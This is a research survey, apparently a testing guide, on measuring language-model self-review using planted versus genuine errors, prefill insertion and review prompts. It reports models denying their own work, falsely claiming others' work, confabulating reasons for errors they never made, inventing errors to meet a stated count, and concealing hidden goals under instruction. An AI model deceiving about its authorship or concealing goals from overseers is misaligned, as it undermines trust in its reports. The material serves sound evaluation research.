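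The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5. A false alarm means that the model answered "not me" about text it had produced. In the last column, the writer of the inserted text had five of the model's ordinary answers to imitate.

| Where the inserted text stood | Detected | False alarms | Detected after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% | 0% |
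| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 89% for visible reasoning and 66% for openings, with false alarms of up to 4%. Four of the eight models almost never detected anything. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, had the highest false alarm rate, 7.9% for visible reasoning.

The figure for visible reasoning partly reflects the set-up, because the inserted text began with a reasoning tag that Claude Opus 4.5 rarely prints when it answers a casual question. When the model explained its detections in this condition, it pointed to an unusual format 97% of the time.

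The result for complete earlier replies, the closest to a self-review test, depends heavily on the question, so the 9% is less reassuring than it first appears. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text that the model correctly identifies as not its own and the share of genuine text that it correctly identifies as its own, so 50% is chance. For complete replies, Claude Opus 4.5 was near chance with the standard question. When they let it reason first, or described how insertion works and what signs to look for, its balanced accuracy rose to around 70%. A phase-two prompt that invites careful thought about an earlier answer might have a similar effect, though this experiment did not ask for a review of errors.

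When a system message warned Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text, the model detected more of it. But it also went back on its own untouched earlier replies in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning.

### Correcting a mistake that the model never made

Models often drop an inserted position without noticing that it is not their own. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases and still claimed the inserted reply as its own. In a self-review test, this would look like a successful correction.

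Sometimes the model even explains the supposed mistake. In a further experiment on moral questions, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it was acceptable to wake a niece for school, and inserted an earlier reply saying it was not, because it would disturb her sleep. Asked for a final answer, the model said that waking her was fine and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." The new answer is sensible, and a marker might accept the explanation too. But somebody else had written the first response, so the model had not overthought anything, and its reply does not show whether it can explain its own errors.

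This example also shows why a planted error can be too easy to correct, because the model already has a settled answer that the inserted reply contradicts. Wang and colleagues found that in all eight models, resistance to inserted text depended strongly on whether it opposed the model's usual preference. Changing the text's style had little consistent effect on resistance, but it greatly increased detection in the Claude models. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would disown it rose almost fivefold. A tester who copies an error from another model's answer may therefore find that the tested model disowns it more often. Imitating the tested model's style may produce more corrections, but of a mistake that model would never have made.

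### Models also disown their own work

Models sometimes deny writing answers that are their own. Wang and colleagues showed six models complete records of attempts at programming problems, some their own and some from other models, and asked who had written them. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of them, including most of its own successful attempts. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more often claimed successful attempts. Gemini claimed to have written a working solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

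The preference for successful work complicates self-review, because the faulty answers matter most. A model that tends to disown bad work may falsely reply "I did not write that" when shown its own error. Testers can tell a false denial from a true one only if they know where every answer came from. They should record denials separately from flags, and report how often the model disowns right answers as well as faulty ones.

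Irrelevant details can also lead a model to disown a message. The software that stored and reloaded the records sometimes added a tag to messages from GPT-5.2. The tag was hidden in the normal viewer but visible to Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes gave it as the reason for disowning a message. In one set of chat records, removing the tags changed Claude's attribution rate by 24 percentage points. Testers who give a model its own answers to review should therefore inspect the raw text it receives, since stray formatting can make those answers look like someone else's.

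Models seldom point out a replaced answer unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, most of which had one assistant turn replaced. When asked to rate how likely it was that a particular turn had been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and some older OpenAI models did worse than chance. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. The original turns came from public collections rather than from the models under test, so the experiment measured whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, not whether it recognizes its own writing. Still, a tester can't assume that a model has accepted an answer as its own just because it doesn't object.

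### Recognition without a report

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models react differently to their own text even when nobody asks about it. They measured entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, H is 0. If it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

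Five chat models each answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?", and then read the answers of all five. Every model had lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. This rules out the explanation that one model writes more predictable text than the rest. Models with about 2 billion parameters did not show this difference. In models of about 70 billion it was between 0.1 and 0.4, which is like choosing among 10% to 33% fewer options. A version of Llama 3.1 70B that had not been trained as a chat model showed no such difference.

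Lower entropy doesn't mean that a model has identified who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how probable each token is under the model, and a model usually assigns high probability to its own words. The case for using the model's own answers in self-review requires only that a genuine answer and a planted one can put the model in different states before the review begins. G. and Lindsey did not test whether that difference changes the detection rate.

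They also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could explicitly recognize that its reply had been prefilled. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and after it had answered, they asked whether this had happened. In one case the user asked it to think of a food, and the researchers began its reply with "Haggis is". Across five subjects, the model assigned a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 to its reply having been prefilled. These are not typical detection rates, because the researchers chose the five subjects in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. They also don't report an ordinary rate of false alarms.

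The next experiment shows how the model reached its verdict. A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read and uses them as it writes. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the open request with those for a request to describe haggis, and left the reply unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four subjects. A similar swap could also cause the opposite mistake, making the model deny that a reply was its own when it had freely chosen the topic. This worked in all eight subjects they tried, although the timing of the swap mattered in some.

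The model apparently compared the reply with what the request had prepared it to say. A planted error could stand out in the same way, because the model would not have given that answer, even if it never checked whether the answer was true. A genuine error would pass this comparison, since the model did give that answer. The experiment concerned choices of topic in one older model, so applying it to factual errors is a guess, but it suggests how a model could be good at rejecting planted errors and poor at finding its own.

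### Where testers can still insert text

Testers can't always insert text, because some providers block it. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider with assistant messages that broke off mid-sentence. They counted a combination as supporting prefills only if the model continued the sentence in all three trials, and 23 passed. The rest might start a new reply or repeat the unfinished text.

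With the newer Claude models that reject prefills, a tester can't write the first half of an answer and have the model finish it, but can still plant a whole wrong answer in an earlier assistant message.

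## What planted errors can still show

A detection rate measured on planted errors is a poor estimate of how often a model notices its own mistakes. Planted errors are still useful, mainly because they can help show whether a model that leaves a mistake uncorrected lacks the knowledge to fix it or has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

### Known faults in any number

Planting errors is especially useful for studying faults that seldom turn up in genuine answers, such as a particular security hole. In *DebugBench* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 add bugs of chosen types to working programs, and combined these bugs to make more than 2,200 programs with two, three or four bugs each. They preferred planting bugs to using existing collections of real ones partly because a model might have seen those collections during training.

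*Tricky²* (2026) describes a similar collection, in which two OpenAI models added bugs to programs that already contained human mistakes. The researchers say that natural model errors would be more realistic but can't feasibly be collected at scale, partly because too little is known about where code came from. A tester who runs phase one knows where the answers came from, so doesn't have that problem.

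Planting errors also makes explanations easier to mark. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Markers could then check whether a criticism mentioned the known bug. Without the description, they might struggle to verify an obscure criticism or to notice that it had missed something important. Markers agreed with each other more often when they had the description.

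Planted errors can be hard to find. The contractors had access to a model critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than a comparison set of ChatGPT's natural bugs. That set was probably easier than natural bugs in general, because it contained only bugs that a person had already caught.

Every model can review the same set of planted errors. If two models review their own answers, one may get a higher detection rate simply because its mistakes are easier to spot. A shared set removes that difference, but it tests how well the models review answers they didn't write.

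### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used planted errors to test whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct an error or has that knowledge but doesn't use it. The model saw the same question and the same wrong answer in two ways. In the first, the user's message contained both, and the model replied in a new turn. In the second, the user's message contained only the question, and the wrong answer was prefilled in the model's own turn, which the model could continue or end.

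One item asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer 3. In Tsui's illustration, the model replies that the 3 is wrong and the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the error is in its own answer. The model can do the sum, so a lack of arithmetic ability can't explain why it left the 3 in its own answer uncorrected.

Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

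blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn)

The model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that it succeeds equally often whether the error is in its own turn or the user's. A blind spot of 1 means that it sometimes succeeds when the error is in the user's turn but never when the same error is in its own. If it never succeeds in either case, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

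Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly answered 65.2% of a set of grade-school maths problems when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019 / 0.652, or 0.97.

Tsui built three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the next letter of the alphabet or the larger of two numbers.
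- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model really made. They still count as planted here, because the models under test didn't make them.

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning, at a temperature of 0. The table shows the average share of items they answered correctly. The last column gives the results when he added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

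| Error set | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to solve most of the items they had left wrong.

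### What the blind spot leaves out

The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many errors a model corrects. Llama 3.1 8B had similar blind spots on PRM800K-SC (0.89) and GSM8K-SC (0.97). But on PRM800K-SC it succeeded only 18.1% of the time even when the error was in the user's turn. A lack of skill could explain most of its failures on PRM800K-SC, but not most of those on GSM8K-SC.

The two conditions also differ in the error's position in the conversation, not just its apparent author. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but when the error is in its own turn, it has to interrupt an answer that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the role label from the position in the conversation, and he limits his claims to "conversational role rather than authorship".

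Nobody asked the models to review anything, either, so the 64.5% describes spontaneous correction. The gap might be much smaller with a phase-two request. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), researchers asked models to judge their own answers immediately after giving them. The models accepted these answers in much the same pattern as when they served as outside judges. Khullar and colleagues did find leniency under an explicit request, in ratings of code and of how harmful a model's own stories were, so a request doesn't always remove the gap.

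The experiment also can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, because all the answers in the three sets are wrong. In SCLI5, 142 of the 286 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model can get those right just by switching its answer.

### Looking for the cause

Tsui also used the matched pairs to look for a cause inside the models, which required showing a model the same error in its own turn and in the user's turn. He averaged the difference in internal activations between the two conditions, then subtracted this average while the model processed an error in its own turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K-SC, this raised the success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model's success rate was 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn, so the adjustment closed a little over a third of the gap.

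Training seems to explain much of the blind spot. Words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in the example replies that developers use to train ordinary chat models, but common in those used for reasoning models. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections and reports a 76% smaller blind spot. Most of this reduction reflects better self-correction. On GSM8K-SC, the model's success at correcting errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. A small part of the reduction occurred because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn on two of the three sets, which also lowers the ratio used to measure the blind spot.

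Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about the models that most people now use for hard problems. Tsui also measured a blind spot of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025.

### The check on genuine errors

Tsui then tested genuine errors. He took wrong answers by three small models (Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) from two public collections and showed each answer, in the user's turn, to the model that had written it. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the collection.

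This range and the 64.5% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 errors, and a model corrects 800 of them when they appear in the user's turn and 284 when they appear in its own. The blind spot is 1 − 284/800, or 64.5%.

Now suppose the tester collects 1,000 genuine errors. The collection includes only answers that the model finished without correcting the mistake, so the success rate in the model's own turn must be 0. If the model corrects 80 of them in the user's turn, the formula gives 1 − 0/80, or 100%. It would also give 100% for a single correction, so it is useless here. The informative figure is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%, the kind of figure Tsui reports for genuine errors.

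A fairer comparison uses the success rate in the user's turn for both kinds of error:

| Model | Other models' errors (PRM800K-SC) | Its own errors (ProcessBench) | Its own errors, without the two hardest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |

ProcessBench is a collection of maths solutions with known errors. All three models did worse on their own errors, and the two Qwen models did far worse. But the problems differ too. A model's own errors all come from problems it failed, while PRM800K-SC includes problems it might have solved easily. We can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the origin of the errors and how much to the difficulty of the problems.

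Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of a model's own errors that it had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be too high, since a fresh attempt at the problem would sometimes succeed by luck. The counts are also small. Qwen2.5 7B corrected only four of its 76 factual errors (5.3%).

Planted errors can still show that models sometimes fail to correct mistakes they have the knowledge to correct, and that moving the text can make a large difference. The 64.5% figure doesn't mean that models could fix that share of their own errors, and Tsui himself describes it as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how models behave in use.

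Moving the text to the user's turn did not help with roughly nine out of ten genuine errors, which is a strong reason not to use results from planted errors to predict self-review. This doesn't prove that the models lacked the necessary knowledge in all those cases, since a model can fail to use what it knows whether the text is in its own turn or the user's.

### Altering a model's own reasoning

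A compromise is to let the model start its own solution, then change one detail before it continues. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

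In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated the overtime rate with 1.5, then corrected the multiplier to the 1.2 given in the problem.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with beginnings written by a different model and altered in the same way. The table shows the share of grade-school maths problems that four of the models solved.

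| Model | No alteration | Own beginning, altered | Another model's beginning, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

For most models, it made little difference who had written the beginning. But QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, recovered almost three times as often when it had written the beginning itself. After reading its continuations, the researchers concluded that QwQ checks its work only when the preceding text is in a familiar style. A tester who gave QwQ another model's text would therefore underestimate its ability to recover.

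This method keeps the model's style and approach to the problem, but the error is still planted. Silver and colleagues say that their errors may be artificially easy to correct, and the overtime example supports this, since the model only had to reread the question. They suggest a better method for testers who run the model themselves and can see its token probabilities, which is to choose a wrong continuation that the model already gave a high probability. The planted error is then one the model might well have made.

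Newer reasoning models recover well from this kind of interference. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning and inserted false mathematical facts, wrong steps, random characters or passages from Wikipedia. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, though irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning. An error-free paraphrase of the model's reasoning, however, reduced accuracy. The paraphrases tended to leave out expressions of doubt such as "wait", which fits Tsui's finding that this word prompts correction.

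Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so any failure came from the interference and not from a lack of ability. This also excluded the problems that a model gets wrong by itself, which are the ones that matter in self-review.

### Training on constructed mistakes

Planted errors can also be useful for training, though the small models that Wu and colleagues trained on them rarely learned to correct their real errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, had more success with a different aim, which was to teach a model to admit what it already knew to be false.

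They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two training conversations from each question. In one, the assistant gives the right answer and, when asked, confirms that it was true. In the other, it gives the wrong answer and then admits that it was false. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it learned both to make the mistakes and to admit them.

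They then tested it on long tasks with a secret aim, which the system message told it to conceal. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden goal. They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of admissions that were true) and recall (R, the share of hidden goals that the model admitted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The original model never admitted a hidden goal and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, although its training had involved no secret aims.

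The result depended on training the model to produce the wrong answers. When Li and colleagues kept those answers in the conversations as context but trained the model only on the admissions, detection of hidden goals fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed nothing about the content of the goals on any of the four. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like something the model would write, partly restored the effect. Wu and colleagues also did not train their models to write the wrong steps, which may be one reason their training transferred so poorly, though the models and tasks differed too much to be sure.

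In a further experiment, Li and colleagues chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false largely removed the transfer to hidden goals, while training it to call the answer true, as it believed, restored much of the transfer. The method apparently teaches a model to report its beliefs honestly, so it should help little in finding errors that the model believes.

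### Choosing the kind of error

| What the tester wants to know | Errors to use |
|---|---|
| How many of its own mistakes will this model flag? | Genuine errors |
| Can the model recognise one particular kind of fault? | Planted errors of that kind |
| Which model is the best reviewer of other people's work? | One set of errors for all the models |
| Does the position of an error affect whether the model corrects it? | The same planted errors in both positions |
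| Could the model have corrected the mistakes it left in its answers? | Genuine errors, shown again in the user's turn |
| Has training taught the model to correct itself? | Genuine errors that the model makes after the training |

A self-review evaluation can include both the model's own errors and planted ones. If the model flags neither its own errors nor obvious planted ones, the wording of the phase-two request may be at fault. If it flags most of the planted errors but few of its own, it has understood the request and is willing to report faults, so the tester can look for another explanation for the errors it missed. The tester needs to report the two detection rates separately, because an average would depend on how many errors were planted. Reviewing planted errors in separate conversations is also safer, because a model that notices an answer it didn't write may start to disown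 its real answers too.

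## Phase two: handing the answers back for review

Phase two begins with a set of saved answers, each marked right or faulty, and a model that hasn't seen the marks. The tester has to decide where in the conversation the review takes place, how much of the original work to show, whether to say who wrote it and how to word the request. The right choices depend on the purpose of the test. Some testers want to know how a model reviews its answers in ordinary use, when a user types "can you check that?" under a reply, while others want to know how well it can review them under the best conditions.

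### Where the review takes place

| Format | What the model sees | Question the format answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | The task, with a request to check the answer before finishing | Does the model catch faults when told in advance to check? |
| Next turn | The whole conversation so far | How does the model respond when a user asks for a check? |
| Fresh conversation, with the reasoning | The question, the reasoning and the answer | Can the model find the step that went wrong? |
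| Fresh conversation, answer only | The question and the answer | How well can the model judge the answer without its earlier work in view? |

Having the model review its answer in the same reply doesn't quite fit the two-phase design. The request for a review normally has to come before the answer, so the model knows about the review while it is answering and may answer more carefully. Asking for the review in the next turn avoids this problem and is closest to what users do. However, the model may then be too lenient, as Khullar and colleagues found when models rated code they had just written.

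A fresh conversation removes the earlier exchange, but the tester still has to supply the original request. Without it, the model could not notice that an answer had ignored an instruction. This format also matches one ordinary use, in which a company's software sends each answer to a separate review step before anyone reads it.

### Cross-Context Review

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each document received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions.

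Song scored the reviews with F1, the same combination of precision and recall that Li and colleagues used for admissions of hidden goals. Here precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviews identified.

The average review in a fresh session reported 4.5 problems, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. Precision was 31.5% and recall was 27.1%, which gives an F1 of about 29%. The published figure is slightly lower because Song calculated F1 for each document and averaged the results.

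| Review | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The document | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the document | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

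The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later went back to the records and found that, in the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output, so he excluded the run. Because it had a low score, the average F1 for that condition rose from 24.5% to 27.1%. The fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review was then no longer statistically significant, as p rose from 0.043 to 0.26, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

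The advantage over a second review in the same session remained significant after the correction (p = 0.004). But the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, so the language may account for some of the difference. The program matched reported problems to planted errors by comparing the reviews' wording with descriptions in Korean, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

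Scores also varied a lot between runs. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in the first run and 23.7% in the third, a far larger gap than the 1.5 points between the top two conditions. A tester who ran each format once could easily have ranked them wrongly.

Because the errors were planted, the study can't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes in either kind of session. It may also understate the benefit of a fresh session. When a model makes a genuine error, the session history can contain the reasoning that led to it, and the model may accept that reasoning again on review. A planted error has no such reasoning behind it. The low precision is also hard to interpret, because any genuine mistake of its own that Claude reported would count as a false alarm.

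F1 has its own weakness for self-review because it depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67% if half its answers are wrong and under 10% if 5% are. Song's comparison avoids this problem because all four conditions used the same documents. Two models reviewing their own answers will usually have different error rates, so their F1 scores are not comparable.

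### With or without the original reasoning

Showing a model the reasoning behind its answer gives it more to check, but can also make it keep a wrong answer. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5 27B on multiple-choice questions, including 100 borderline ones that it had answered correctly in three to five of seven trials. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then chose an option. When Ni returned the model's wrong answer to a borderline question, along with its reasoning, and asked it to keep or change the answer, it switched to the right one in 8.5% of cases.

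For comparison, Ni asked the model the same questions again without showing it the first answer, and it got 21.4% of them right. Ni used greedy sampling in both runs, so the answers changed because of small computational differences, which can affect the output even with greedy sampling. So the model was more likely to correct a wrong answer by chance when it started again than by reviewing its own reasoning.

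In another condition, a message gave the model the right answer without a reason. The model accepted that answer 80.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 23.3% of the time when its own reasoning was visible. These figures come from a single model. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not accept the answer key for 21 of the 100 borderline questions.

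Ni also tried showing the model only the conclusion of its earlier answer, but reports the effect just for answers that were right at first. When another participant argued for a wrong option, seeing its own full reasoning protected the model's right answer by 8.8 percentage points more than seeing the conclusion alone. The full version was also longer, so the difference may not come from the reasoning itself. If the effect is the same for wrong answers, leaving out the reasoning would make a model more willing to change both right and wrong answers.

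Including the reasoning helps a tester who wants to score explanations, because a model that sees only "Answer: B" can mark B as wrong but can't identify the step where the mistake occurred.

### Saying who wrote the answer

If the review takes place in the next turn of the same conversation, the answer appears as the model's own. In a fresh conversation, the tester can say "you wrote this earlier", attribute the answer to somebody else or say nothing. Khullar and colleagues found that telling the model who wrote a piece of code barely changed its ratings. Ni got a similar result by presenting the model's right answers either as its previous turn or as another participant's solution. The two versions protected the answers against a wrong suggestion by 22.3 and 22.2 points, though the data can't rule out a difference of about five points.

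Role labels had a much larger effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. Attributing a faulty text to another role raised the rate of explicit correction by 27 to 53 percentage points, depending on the wording of the request. The increase was statistically significant for four of the five wordings. Both this result and Ni's could hold, because this experiment tested whether a model corrects a fault, while Ni tested whether it keeps a right answer under pressure.

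In a fresh conversation, it is safest not to say who wrote the answer, unless the tester wants to measure the effect of saying so. Telling the model that another person wrote it may produce more corrections, but those would show how the model treats other people's work.

### A neutral request and some leading ones

A neutral request tells the model what to decide without hinting at the decision. For example:

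> Here is a question and an answer to it. The answer may be right or it may contain a fault. Check the answer, then write "right" or "faulty" on the last line of your reply.

The prompt "Find the mistake" presupposes that there is one, so a model that follows it has to wrongly report one whenever the answer is right. "Are you sure?" doesn't mention a mistake, but people seldom ask it about an answer they accept, so the model may take it as a hint that the answer is wrong. It still suits studies of ordinary use, because users do type it.

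Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, compared the effects of replying "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" to models' answers on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They applied each challenge separately to the same first answers and counted how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it corrected.

| Model | Right at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Repaired | Lost after "You are wrong!" | Repaired |
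|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude lost 7% of its right answers after the question and 71% after the accusation, yet corrected almost the same number of wrong ones under both prompts. GPT-5.2, by contrast, lost more right answers after the question. A tester who used only one of these prompts would misjudge which model is steadier. The figures count changed answers, which are not exactly the same as flags, because a model can admit doubt but keep its answer, or replace one wrong answer with another.

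Telling a model how many errors there are can largely determine how many it reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) had six models look for language errors in 123 passages from essays. Merely telling the models that the text had errors and instructing them to find those errors, instead of asking "Does this text have errors?", had little effect. The average count rose by about 0.6 in two models and did not change reliably in the other four.

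Yang then told the models that there were either two more or two fewer errors than there really were. Switching between these numbers, which were four apart, changed the reported count by 3.3 to 3.7 in the four GPT and Claude models but by only about 0.2 in the two Gemini models. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. Even giving the models the true number improved their counts far more than their ability to locate the errors. The models hadn't written the essays, but telling a model how many of its own answers are wrong carries the same risk.

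A prompt can also suppress flags. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested an instruction for arithmetic problems that made the previous answer the default and allowed a change only for a concrete contradiction. OLMo 3 7B, an open model, had given 1,301 readable answers, of which 533 were right. It changed none of them. It explicitly chose to keep the answer in 869 cases, and Zhang's program recorded a decision to keep it by default in the other 432. A tester who counted only false flags would find none and think the result excellent, but the model had also left 768 wrong answers alone.

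In a separate experiment with 11 models and yes/no questions about short passages, Zhang kept the first answers fixed and tested five review instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the models to keep their answers to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral version lowered it least. With more forceful instructions to switch, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even in the "neutral" version, Zhang told the models to change an answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it, which favoured keeping the answer.

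More flags can be an improvement if the extra ones are correct. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that stressed verification raised the detection rate of two models from 12.1% to 22.2% on 145 known errors, such as invalid statistical claims. The tester also has to compare the rates of false flags to tell whether such a prompt makes a model better at finding errors or just more critical.

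Even the order of the options can matter. Kamoi and colleagues found that 12 older models detected more errors when "error" came before "no error" in the prompt. The average increase was 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on the rest of the wording, but the strongest models hardly changed. The tester can guard against this by using "right or faulty" for a randomly chosen half of the answers and "faulty or right" for the rest.

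### One answer at a time or a batch

Reviewing each answer in its own conversation keeps the verdicts separate, but takes one request per answer. A tester can save time by handing back 20 answers at once and asking for the numbers of the faulty ones. No study seems to directly compare the two methods on a model's own answers.

Showing the model 20 answers together could change its verdicts. It may compare the answers and flag the weakest, even if all are right. It may also expect a certain number of faults and stop looking once it has found that many. Earlier verdicts in the list could influence later ones. In that case, the 10-point margin of error calculated in phase one for 96 faulty answers would no longer hold, because it assumes independent verdicts.

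Batches are the natural choice for studying how a model reviews a long piece of work, because users would also ask about the whole piece. A detection rate is easier to interpret when the model reviews one answer at a time. If the tester can only afford to use batches, it would help to shuffle the answers, vary the number of faulty ones and repeat part of the test with single answers to see whether the rate changes.

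### Verdict first or explanation first

A model that gives its verdict before writing out a check may then make up support for that verdict, as models did in the "snowballing" experiments. If the prompt asks for the check first, the model can base its verdict on the result.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models correct more of their mistakes when they can write more before answering again. Four small open models first answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Lee then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens and 43.2% when allowed up to 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

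OLMo 2 7B never changed an answer when it had to give its final choice immediately. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 33.7% of its wrong answers and changed 19.7% of its right ones. A tester who allowed only immediate answers would have concluded that this model never changes its answer when challenged.

Part of this gain may come simply from letting the models reason before answering, which they had no space to do in the first round. Asking the question again with the same space for reasoning, but without the first answer or the challenge, would show how much of the gain remains without a review.

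Reasoning models work through a problem before they write the visible reply, so it probably matters less whether they give the verdict or the explanation first. Lee turned off this reasoning in the Qwen3 models.

Asking for an explanation can also make a model report faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, a second also asked for a brief explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no. The models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt asked for explanations and fixes. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, but a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a request for a fix can suggest that something needs fixing.

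*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes a prompt that reduces this tendency. The model lists what the program is supposed to do, checks the program against each item, and only then gives a verdict. It doesn't have to explain a fault that may not exist.

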